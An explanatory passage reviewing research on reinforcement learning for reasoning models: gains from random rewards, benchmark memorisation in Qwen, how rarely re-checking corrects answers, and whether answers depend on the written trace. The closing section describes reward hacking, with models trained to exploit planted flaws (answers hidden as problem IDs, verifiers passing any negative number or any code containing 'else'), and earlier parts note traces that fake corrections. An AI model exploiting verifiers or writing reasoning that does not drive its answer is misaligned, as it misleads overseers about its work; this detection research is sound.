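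Before reinforcement learning, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained code. Of those, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%.

These figures can account for part of the gain. If the two accuracies stayed fixed while the share of responses with code rose to 95%, overall accuracy would rise by about 10 points, to 0.95 × 60.9 + 0.05 × 28.0 ≈ 59.3%. Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a more direct test. When they made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose 15 points to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. One of the Olmo models already wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right more often without it, so strengthening that habit would not help.

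Rewarding every response that contained "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although a similar flaw in the verifier destroyed other models' ability to add decimals. The results presumably differed because the outputs Qwen2.5-Math-7B imagined for its code were often right.

Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses without Python, the gain disappeared, as expected if code caused it. But under the same restriction, the wrong-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They also found that avoiding repetition was a useful habit that was easy to strengthen, since rewarding responses that didn't repeat themselves raised the model's score.

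### Much of the gain was available without training

Shao and colleagues also put a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", meaningless placeholder text, before each problem. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, nearly as large a gain as random rewards produced. Other meaningless prompts didn't always help. Still, since placeholder text could raise accuracy by 19 points, the model was probably performing well below its ability with the default prompt.

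In an online analysis of seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most reported a much lower score for the starting model than its official release or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured accuracy. They argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce the same improvement without changing any parameters.

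Learning to put answers in the box does not fully explain the improvement, at least for the Latin placeholder prompt. The grader could read an answer in 78.9% of responses under the default prompt and 84.1% under the Latin one. If it marked all unreadable answers wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 63% to 82%, so the prompt must also have changed how well the model solved or remembered the problems.

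### Completing test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the main cause is contamination. They gave models the beginning of a test question and asked them to continue it. One MATH-500 question is "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and correctly answered 7, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

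This is how often each model reproduced the rest of a question word for word from its first 60%:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some questions have predictable endings, which may explain Llama's 3.8% but can't explain Qwen's 54.6%, especially as Qwen's rate fell to zero on tests that appeared after its release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem's text. That is higher than the 49.4% it scored on complete problems in Shao and colleagues' setup, although the prompts and grading differed.

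Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on problems it couldn't have seen: randomly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. The model's answers would rarely match every decimal, so they used a reward between 0 and 1 based on how close each answer was to the correct one. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on five-step problems and hardly at all on ten-step ones. With inverted rewards, its performance quickly collapsed.

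They conclude that this rules out mathematical strength as the explanation, since a strong model should also benefit from random rewards on clean problems. This conclusion is too strong, because long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new to the model, and the model may have had no useful behavior on these problems for random rewards to strengthen.

The contamination account depends on something like clipping. Wu and colleagues likewise argue that a model that has memorised a solution gives most of the solution's tokens a high probability, so clipping pushes them up further. On ten-step arithmetic, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and its clipping limits of 0.4 and 0.6 can both apply, so there is no comparable upward drift. Clipping therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and those tokens spell out right answers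 because of contamination.

It is harder to tell how much of Qwen's gain came from recalling specific answers. Shao and colleagues note that the model still solved familiar benchmark questions when the numbers were changed, which it couldn't have done by repeating stored answers. But when the same questions were given a different story, the model stopped writing code. It seems to have remembered the general form of such problems more than their answers.

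### Confidence and model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and contamination as sufficient explanations. (They are unrelated to the two teams led by a Chen that appeared earlier.) They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and argue that it is too small to be a useful learning signal. What clipping does, on their account, is reduce the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different responses:

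$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability of response *y*. A model that picks between two responses with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that picks the first response 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

Lower entropy can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 60% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will always get that problem right, but it would always get it wrong if the percentages were reversed. Chen, Li and colleagues likewise find that reducing entropy isn't enough on its own to improve a model.

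They therefore add a second factor, the model's accuracy. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses for the coin flip to reward. In a group of 16 responses, a model that is right half the time will have four wrong ones rewarded on average, while one that is right 90% of the time will have 0.8. This could explain why random rewards do less harm to strong models. It is less clear why random rewards would help them, since the coin flip also penalises half of a strong model's right answers.

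Chen, Li and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, which is evidence against an explanation specific to Qwen2.5-Math. This evidence is limited because QwQ also comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, some of the models had been trained on another model's outputs, and most of the testing was on MATH-500. Their paper cites Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

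### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of *T* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t)\Big)$$

where *P*(*y*ₜ) is the probability of each token given everything before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

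When Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and Olmo, both rose. Yan and colleagues infer that Qwen was losing some of its general grasp of language while learning to go directly from prompts to memorised answers. The fall in answer perplexity fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the model had become better at solving the problems. The rise in full-text perplexity isn't specific to recall either, since it also occurred in Llama and Olmo, which hadn't memorised the test.

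Next, they used activation patching to find where in the network the change mattered. They ran the untrained model, replaced its internal activity at one layer with the trained model's, and checked whether it got the right answer. Patching the feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge, worked better than patching the attention heads. It worked well from the early layers through layer 20, but suddenly stopped working at layer 21. In Llama, it worked poorly at every layer.

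Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. The patching result alone doesn't single out those layers, because patching earlier layers worked about as well. They also based their choice on how much each layer's feed-forward block changes the model's predictions, which began to increase around the same layers.

Finally, the researchers scaled the activity of certain neurons in these layers up or down. This raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests and, by their account, left general reasoning intact. This is the study's best causal evidence that the improvement depends on those neurons, but it doesn't establish that the neurons retrieve answers. The study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions the model had learned to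 solve or got right by luck.

LiveMathBench was the control, because the model couldn't have memorised its questions. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Perplexity stayed high on this test, and the model became no better at completing its questions. This makes recall a more convincing explanation for the gains on MATH-500, but the control has only 100 questions, so a small gain means only a few more correct answers.

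The results on Minerva, their other main benchmark, are harder to explain by memorization. They chose Minerva as a contaminated set because spurious rewards changed scores on it so much, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions in Wu and colleagues' test. Either that test misses some kinds of memorization, or random rewards can produce a large gain with little recall.

### Random rewards as a test of dormant ability

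*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that gains can occur without recall. The study applied reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 2 7B saved at different stages of its original training, using newly generated arithmetic problems. Early copies barely improved even with true rewards. Later copies improved with true rewards but not much with random ones. In copies saved after the developers began adding curated, task-focused data, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

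The starting score was a poor predictor of how high training could raise it. Two copies both began at 3.5%, but in their best runs with true rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Mao and colleagues use the term "reachability" for the performance a model can attain within a given training budget. They propose measuring it with random rewards, because these contain no information about which answers are right.

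In one experiment, they trained two copies on exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The earlier copy came from just before the curated data and the later one from shortly after its introduction. Each row covers 16 runs:

| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
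| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later copy gained more from the same material, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn reward can't be the only cause. This counts against Chen, Li and colleagues' account as a complete explanation, though the quality of the responses may matter too.

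The 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. An average gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs is 72 points in total, and the best run alone accounts for 66.5 of them. The other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Picking the best run required checking answers, so the selection used information about correctness even though the reward contained none. The last row is better evidence because its average gain depends less on a single run.

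Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format. One copy of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy in its best run. When they made the whole prompt random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have reached 68.5% by remembering answers, because the training contained no questions and the test problems were new. It probably learned to respond to the instruction more consistently, using arithmetic it could already do.

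The same family of models had gained little from random rewards in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different tests, and Mao and colleagues ran many more repeats, which made a lucky result more likely.

### What true rewards add

Random rewards seem able to raise a model's score by helping it recall memorized answers, which is a shortcut, and by helping it make better use of methods it already has, which isn't necessarily a shortcut. Nobody has cleanly separated these two effects on MATH-500.

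Training with true rewards also has other effects. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, true rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code at first too, but the code became less common as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. True rewards still helped when solutions containing Python received no reward. They also improved Olmo 2, had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, and took Qwen past its previous best on random arithmetic. Recall of old test questions can't explain these last three results.

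True rewards may still produce some of their gain in the same way as random ones. Readers of a study that reported only the 29.1-point gain on MATH-500 would not have known that random rewards could produce a gain of 21.4 points. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control and testing several model families. These checks matter more because Qwen dominates this field. Moving to a newer Qwen model doesn't remove the problem, since Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

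## How often a model's re-checking changes its answer

A direct way to measure what a trained model's checks achieve is to read its finished traces and count how often the answer changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model.

A language model marked each line of a trace that stated a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The text between one candidate answer and the next counted as a reflection. A reflection was confirmatory if the answer stayed the same and corrective if a wrong answer became right.

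Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of reflections confirmed an answer the model had already given, and usually under 2% corrected one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens but raised its accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. They conclude that reflections rarely fix mistakes and that the result depends mainly on the first answer.

### A perfect checker would also mostly confirm

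The 90% figure is weak evidence that the checks are poor. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 800 of 1,000 problems, and it re-checks every answer four times. If its checking is perfect, the first re-check corrects every wrong answer, so 200 of the 4,000 re-checks are corrective and 3,800, or 95%, are confirmatory. If the checks did nothing at all, 100% would be confirmatory. Four re-checks is realistic, since the models averaged between 2.5 and 9.3 candidate answers per trace, depending on the model and benchmark.

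It is more useful to know what share of the wrong first answers the model corrected. The paper gives the accuracy of first and final answers, which is enough to calculate a net version:

$$\frac{\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy}}{100\% - \text{first accuracy}}$$

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the net gain in correct answers is (97.4 − 92.2)/(100 − 92.2) ≈ 67% of the answers that were wrong at first. The model corrected at least this share, because any right answers it changed to wrong ones reduce the net gain.

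| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Qwen3-8B, final answer | Net share corrected | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 29% to 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 12% to 28% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | −29% to 18% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 2% to 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | −3% to 9% |

Re-checking fixed a large share of the errors on the easiest benchmark but few of those on AIME. The checks on AIME may still have been genuine. To correct an answer, a model has to notice the error and then find a better answer, and a model that can't solve a problem may fail at the second step however well it checks.

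Some of the extra re-checking that models do on easy problems is evidently useful. In the table, Qwen3-8B gained 5.2 points from re-checking on MATH-500 but only 0.4 on the harder AIME 2024. This changes how to read a result from Kang and colleagues, who found that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones and took this as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

The 67% may be too high. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, close to the extractor's error rate. If the extractor got a first answer wrong and the next one right, the pair would look like a correction. Kang and colleagues also tried stopping the model as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This lowered the score by 3.0 points on MATH-500, less than the table implies, and by 4.2 points on AIME 2024, much more than the table implies. The detector may sometimes have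 stopped the model before it had finished a first solution. The contrast between easy and hard problems is probably real, but smaller than it looks.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results. It compares first solutions with later ones, excluding cases where both were right. In the remaining cases for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, both were wrong in 79.1%, only the later ones were right in 5.4%, and only the first was right in 15.5%. The model therefore corrected about 6% of its wrong first solutions (5.4 out of 84.5), close to the 9% in the table. But it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, which is harder to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' results, where the same model gained accuracy on the same benchmark. The difference may be because Jiang and colleagues compared whole solutions, while Kang and colleagues compared every stated answer.

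### Training mostly improves the first answer

Models trained on long, reflective traces do better, which is puzzling if reflections correct so little. Kang and colleagues took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off after the first statement, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection had about half as many problems as the one with the least.

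With traces from Qwen3-8B, the most reflective version scored 4.05 points higher on average than the least reflective one. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of this difference and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1 the split was more even, with 2.65 points from first answers and 1.15 from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections expose the model to several ways to solve the same problem.

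They also varied how many of the training traces contained a successful correction, from none to all. Whatever the proportion, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training a model to imitate corrections apparently doesn't teach it to correct itself.

That result came from training by imitation, and reinforcement learning might work differently. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RLVR. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Since fewer first answers were wrong after training, the models must have been correcting a slightly larger share of the wrong ones, but most of the improvement clearly came from better first answers.

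However, this count includes only changes made after the model first states an answer. If RLVR taught a model to catch its mistakes while working towards that answer, the benefit would appear only in better first answers.

### Checks in the middle of a solution

*Self-Verification Dilemma* found that 85% to 95% of checks of intermediate results only confirmed the earlier result, so the remaining 5% to 15% found an error. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models wrote an average of 19.1 such checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a final answer. If the first study's rates applied to these traces, a typical trace would contain one to three corrections before the model reached an answer. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different models, problems and definitions.

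Lee and colleagues had language models split 1,260 traces into small steps and label how each step related to earlier ones. When a model explicitly corrected itself, a judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of their replacements as correct. The replacements led to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals. In the reasoning models, about 80% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work.

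Most of the replaced steps had already been judged correct, but the judge saw only the steps that each one was based on, so it could approve a step that followed properly from a misread question. The labels are also imperfect, since the labelling model agreed only moderately with human annotators on the links between steps (0.65 out of 1). Even so, a drop in errors of more than half is good evidence that some mid-solution checks correct errors, which counts of final answers don't show.

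### Changes of strategy

DeepSeek's "aha moment" was supposed to be something more dramatic than catching a slip, namely a sudden change of approach that leads to the solution. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned this into a definition. A model has an "aha" moment on a problem at some point in training if:

1. All earlier saved versions of the model nearly always failed the problem.
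2. Those versions rarely changed strategy while working on it.
3. In the current version, attempts with a change of strategy succeed more often than attempts overall.

They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected over a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. To find changes of strategy, they searched for cues such as "wait" and had GPT-4o judge whether the approach had changed. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators, but this method misses any change that isn't marked by such a cue.

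Changes of strategy appeared in 6.3% of traces. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 1.8% of samples met the full definition, which excludes any problem that an earlier version of the model could sometimes solve. Catching an ordinary error therefore doesn't count.

The same model's accuracy was 2.6% in traces where it changed strategy and 16.4% in traces where it didn't. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, where the model almost never succeeded anyway. On mathematics, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without one. On crosswords, accuracy was higher with a change, at 20.1% compared with 9.6% without one.

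Hard problems may also prompt more changes of strategy. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap on mathematics shrank from 18 points to about 8, and the advantage on crosswords was no longer statistically significant. The remaining gap on mathematics could arise without changing strategy doing harm, because a model may be more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. Similarly, "let me verify" tended to accompany wrong sums before training.

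Changes of strategy became neither more common nor more useful during training. But training barely improved the models, raising the smallest one's score on MATH-500 from 31% to 35%. Stronger models might behave differently, and the paper's test of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't settle this. R1 scored only 54% on MATH-500 in traces without a change of strategy, while a later version scored 98% in Kang and colleagues' study, so the paper's test setup probably lowered R1's score. The paper is also inconsistent about how often R1 changed strategy. The text says at most 0.25%, but a table shows about 5%.

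Spontaneous changes didn't help even when the model was uncertain. Among the 20% of mathematics attempts with the highest entropy, those with a change were still 7 percentage points less accurate, though the difference wasn't significant after statistical controls. When the experimenters reran each problem with "Wait, we need to reconsider" added, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with larger gains where the model had been uncertain. Accuracy on the other two tasks barely changed.

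The gain on mathematics is weaker evidence of checking. The second run corrected 23% of the wrong answers but also made 23% of the right answers wrong. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. The experiment also had no control that added a different sentence, and in Shao and colleagues' experiments, meaningless placeholder text raised a related Qwen model's accuracy by 19 points.

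### More correction in newer models

Most of these counts come from small or older models. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, tested eleven newer ones on 400 rebus puzzles, which hide a word or phrase in an arrangement of pictures and letters. In one, the letters M and A appear inside a large E, which gives "M-A-in-E", or Maine. In each trace, they compared the first answer that the model clearly preferred with its final one:

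| Model | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 of 153 | 9 of 169 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 20 of 203 | 4 of 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 216 | 2 of 37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 42 | 0 of 2 |
| All eleven models | 115 of 1,560 | 33 of 744 |

Every model's final answers were more accurate than its first ones, but the gain was statistically significant for only four individual models. In 103 of the 115 corrections, the trace shows the model reinterpreting the clues to reach the right answer. Qwen 3.8 Max's rate of 23% is respectable given that it got only 57% of the puzzles right overall, and it is well above every rate in the AIME rows of the earlier table.

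The low rates of some other models are hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, among others, ran with their reasoning mode switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of only about 105 characters of reasoning per puzzle, which leaves little room for checking.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often models fixed the problems they detected. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces in which it detected a conflict between its answer and the clues contained no effective revision afterwards. In a follow-up, they stopped traces at a wrong answer, deleted the earlier reasoning but kept the evidence, and let the model continue. This cut how often Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong answer from 48% to 9%, but raised how often it reached the right answer only from 11% to 16%.

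### Checks that only confirm

Counting how often re-checking changes a model's answer doesn't show whether the checks that confirmed an answer were real, because a real check and an empty one can read exactly the same. To tell them apart, researchers have to alter the trace or find the parts of the network, such as attention heads, that carry out the check.

Some confirmations look empty. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied passages that merely approve what came before. In its opening example, a model must arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. It writes 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct", but the right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. Models gave the word "Wait" a lower probability before such passages than before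 other reflections. Blocking the word wherever its probability was low shortened five models' outputs by 8% to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy. The blocked passages were therefore mostly unnecessary, though a sound check of a right answer could also be removed without reducing accuracy.

These remarks also seem to indicate whether a step is correct. In Lee and colleagues' traces, 78% of the steps that a model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it criticised. If the model had expressed approval regardless of a step's content, these rates would not differ in this way. However, it might have been reacting to how hard the step was in general, without checking it.

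### Recovering from planted errors

Researchers can learn more by putting a fault into the trace themselves, since they then know there is something to catch. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a question and started their traces with rambling, wrong or off-topic text. Most of the tests used models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. When asked directly, the larger models almost always recognised off-topic text, such as a passage about photosynthesis in response to a mathematics question. But they often continued such text when it opened their own trace, and accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

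When the planted opening was short and irrelevant, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 it had continued with the wrong topic. In 29 of the 30, the model had at least one "aha moment" in which it re-examined its work, but it was checking details of the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the planted text helped most when that text contained a wrong solution, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

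These tests are somewhat artificial, because a model rarely starts solving a different question unprompted. Jiang and colleagues tested mistakes made while solving the right question by inserting a remark that pointed out an error from early in the trace. Qwen3-8B properly fixed the error 67% of the time during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions. In 64% of those later cases, it changed the wording as if it had made a correction but kept reasoning from the original error.

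## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Some of the text in a trace may have no effect on the answer, like the corrections that Qwen3-8B wrote but didn't use. To measure how much of a trace has no effect, researchers cut it short, alter a step, or look inside the model for an answer it hasn't written yet. These tests can show that a trace doesn't affect the answer, but this doesn't show that the model follows a bad rule.

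### Cutting a trace short

In early answering, the experimenter stops a reasoning trace partway, adds the marker that normally introduces the final answer, and records the model's answer. Suppose two models are asked for 23 × 17 and write the same four lines of reasoning. The table gives invented probabilities that each model would answer 391 if its trace were cut after a given line.

| Last line kept | Model that needs the trace | Model that already knows the answer |
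|---|---|---|
| 23 × 10 = 230 | 10% | 90% |
| 23 × 7 = 161 | 10% | 90% |
| 230 + 161 = 391 | 90% | 90% |
| So the answer is 391. | 90% | 90% |

Nobody could tell these models apart by reading their traces, but early answering separates them at the first line.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a paper by a team based mainly at Stanford University, turns this test into a score called the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens of the trace, and *p*_T the probability after all *T* of them. Then

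$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\Big(\frac{p+q}{2}\Big) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it is 0 if they are equal and 1 if one is 0% and the other 100%. For 10% and 90%, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531. Averaging over the four lines instead of every token gives a CIR of (0.531 + 0.531 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27 for the model that depends on the trace and 0 for the other model.

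CIR also depends on how much the model writes after reaching the answer, because it is an average over the whole trace. Suppose the model that needs the trace adds four more lines to check the result by computing 20 × 17 + 3 × 17. The probability stays at 90% throughout these lines, so CIR halves to 0.13. The check is sound and the answer depends on the original calculation as much as before, but the score is now closer to that of an idle trace.

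The second score, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), comes from the test in which a second model, here GPT-4o-mini, uses the trace to reach an answer with and without the question. The experimenters first delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini's two answers match and 0 if they differ. In the multiplication example, deleting 391 leaves "230 + 161 =", which is easy to finish without the question. Both models would therefore get an SR of 1, although only one of them needed the trace. The score is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still make the answer clear.

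### What answer-only training did to both scores

The Stanford team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of generated puzzle, one at a time, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. These counts support the claim in the paper's title that answer-based rewards don't guarantee useful traces, but not the claim that such rewards usually make traces less useful, since neither score fell on most tasks.

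Tasks that began with a high score tended to end with one, especially for SR, where the correlation was 0.62. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. The 50-point threshold is approximate, because both scores also rose when the team trained on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

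The traces changed in ways that fit these numbers. On a geometry task, the model began writing out the slopes and line equations it needed. On a task of rotating and cropping number grids, its traces shrank to vague plans while its accuracy improved. By the end of training on a number puzzle called Futoshiki, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

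To test whether the low-scoring traces helped, the team trained separate models to answer the same puzzles without a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did as well as the ones trained to reason, or slightly better, with an average difference of 5 points. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were ahead by 18 points. This comparison is better evidence than either score alone because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a truncated trace.

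This result is evidence about the trace, not about the quality of the method. The paper describes the grid-puzzle model as learning shortcuts that bypass step-by-step execution, but we would need a test like HANS, rather than training without a trace, to show whether the method would fail on altered puzzles.

### Two remedies, one with a side effect

One remedy was a little supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The team chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen to imitate only the reasoning in these solutions, not the final answers, and then ran GRPO as before.

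Without the extra training, CIR ended around 0.05, SR below 0.1 and accuracy around 30%. Even two example solutions raised both CIR and SR. With 64, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. With 512, CIR was about the same and SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy with the larger sets ended between roughly 50% and 63%.

Better traces raised accuracy, so the original traces did not go unused simply because the puzzles were too easy to need them. Answer-only training seems to have produced a model that solved what it could without useful written steps, presumably because the model's early attempts contained few such steps to reinforce.

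The other remedy, which adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, needs no example solutions. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. SR rose even under a stricter version that removed any restatement of the question from the trace, so the model wasn't simply copying the question for the second reader.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a serious problem with rewarding CIR. They trained Google's Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on those and on five unfamiliar kinds. They added each score to the reward in turn, for correct responses only:

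| Reward | Familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar puzzles | Average trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% | not given |
| Answer only | 34.5% | 41.8% | 1,890 tokens |
| Answer and CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 tokens |
| Answer and SR | 31.0% | 43.8% | not given |
| Answer and CRoS | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 tokens |

With the CIR reward, only 30% of the traces explicitly derived their answer, compared with 74% under CRoS, Yu and colleagues' own score. They explain that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning. A model can therefore raise its CIR by writing so little useful content that its answer is partly a guess, which any cut is likely to change.

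This needn't contradict the Stanford team's finding that accuracy held up, because that team tested models on the same kind of task they had trained on. The CIR reward lowered Gemma's accuracy by only 2 points on familiar puzzles, or four problems out of 200, but on unfamiliar ones the model did worse than before training. The studies disagree about whether rewarding CIR makes traces more concrete, possibly because they used different models and puzzles.

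CRoS scores a trace by shuffling its lines instead of removing any. If ℓ(*s*) is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given trace *s*, the score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

where the *s̃* are *M* shuffled versions (two in the experiments). Models trained with it were also more likely to admit that a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer, doing so 34.0% of the time against 18.8% with the answer-only reward. But they followed hints more often too, and were less willing to decline unanswerable questions.

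A frozen copy of the original model computes the score, so it measures whether the order of lines matters to that copy, which isn't quite the same as whether a model uses its trace. A model might also depend on several facts that it could have listed in any order, and the score would miss this. The better accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles is promising, though the lead over the SR reward is only 15 problems out of 500.

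### Detecting answers that come too early

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used early answering to detect models that exploit a flaw in their training. They reasoned that exploiting a flaw usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a model that does this should be able to earn its reward from a small part of the trace. Their method, TRACE, cuts a trace at several points, samples answers at each one, and plots the average reward against the share of the trace kept. The score is the area under that curve. In the multiplication example, averaging each column gives a rough version of the score, which is 50% for the model that needs the trace and 90% for the one that doesn't.

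To test the method, the experimenters planted flaws in the prompts or verifiers and trained Qwen2.5 and other models until the models exploited them. In mathematics, the prompt gave the right answer disguised as the problem's ID number, or the verifier accepted any negative number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution, or the verifier passed any program containing "else". A response counted as an exploit if it failed once the experimenters replaced the hint in the prompt with a wrong one or repaired the verifier.

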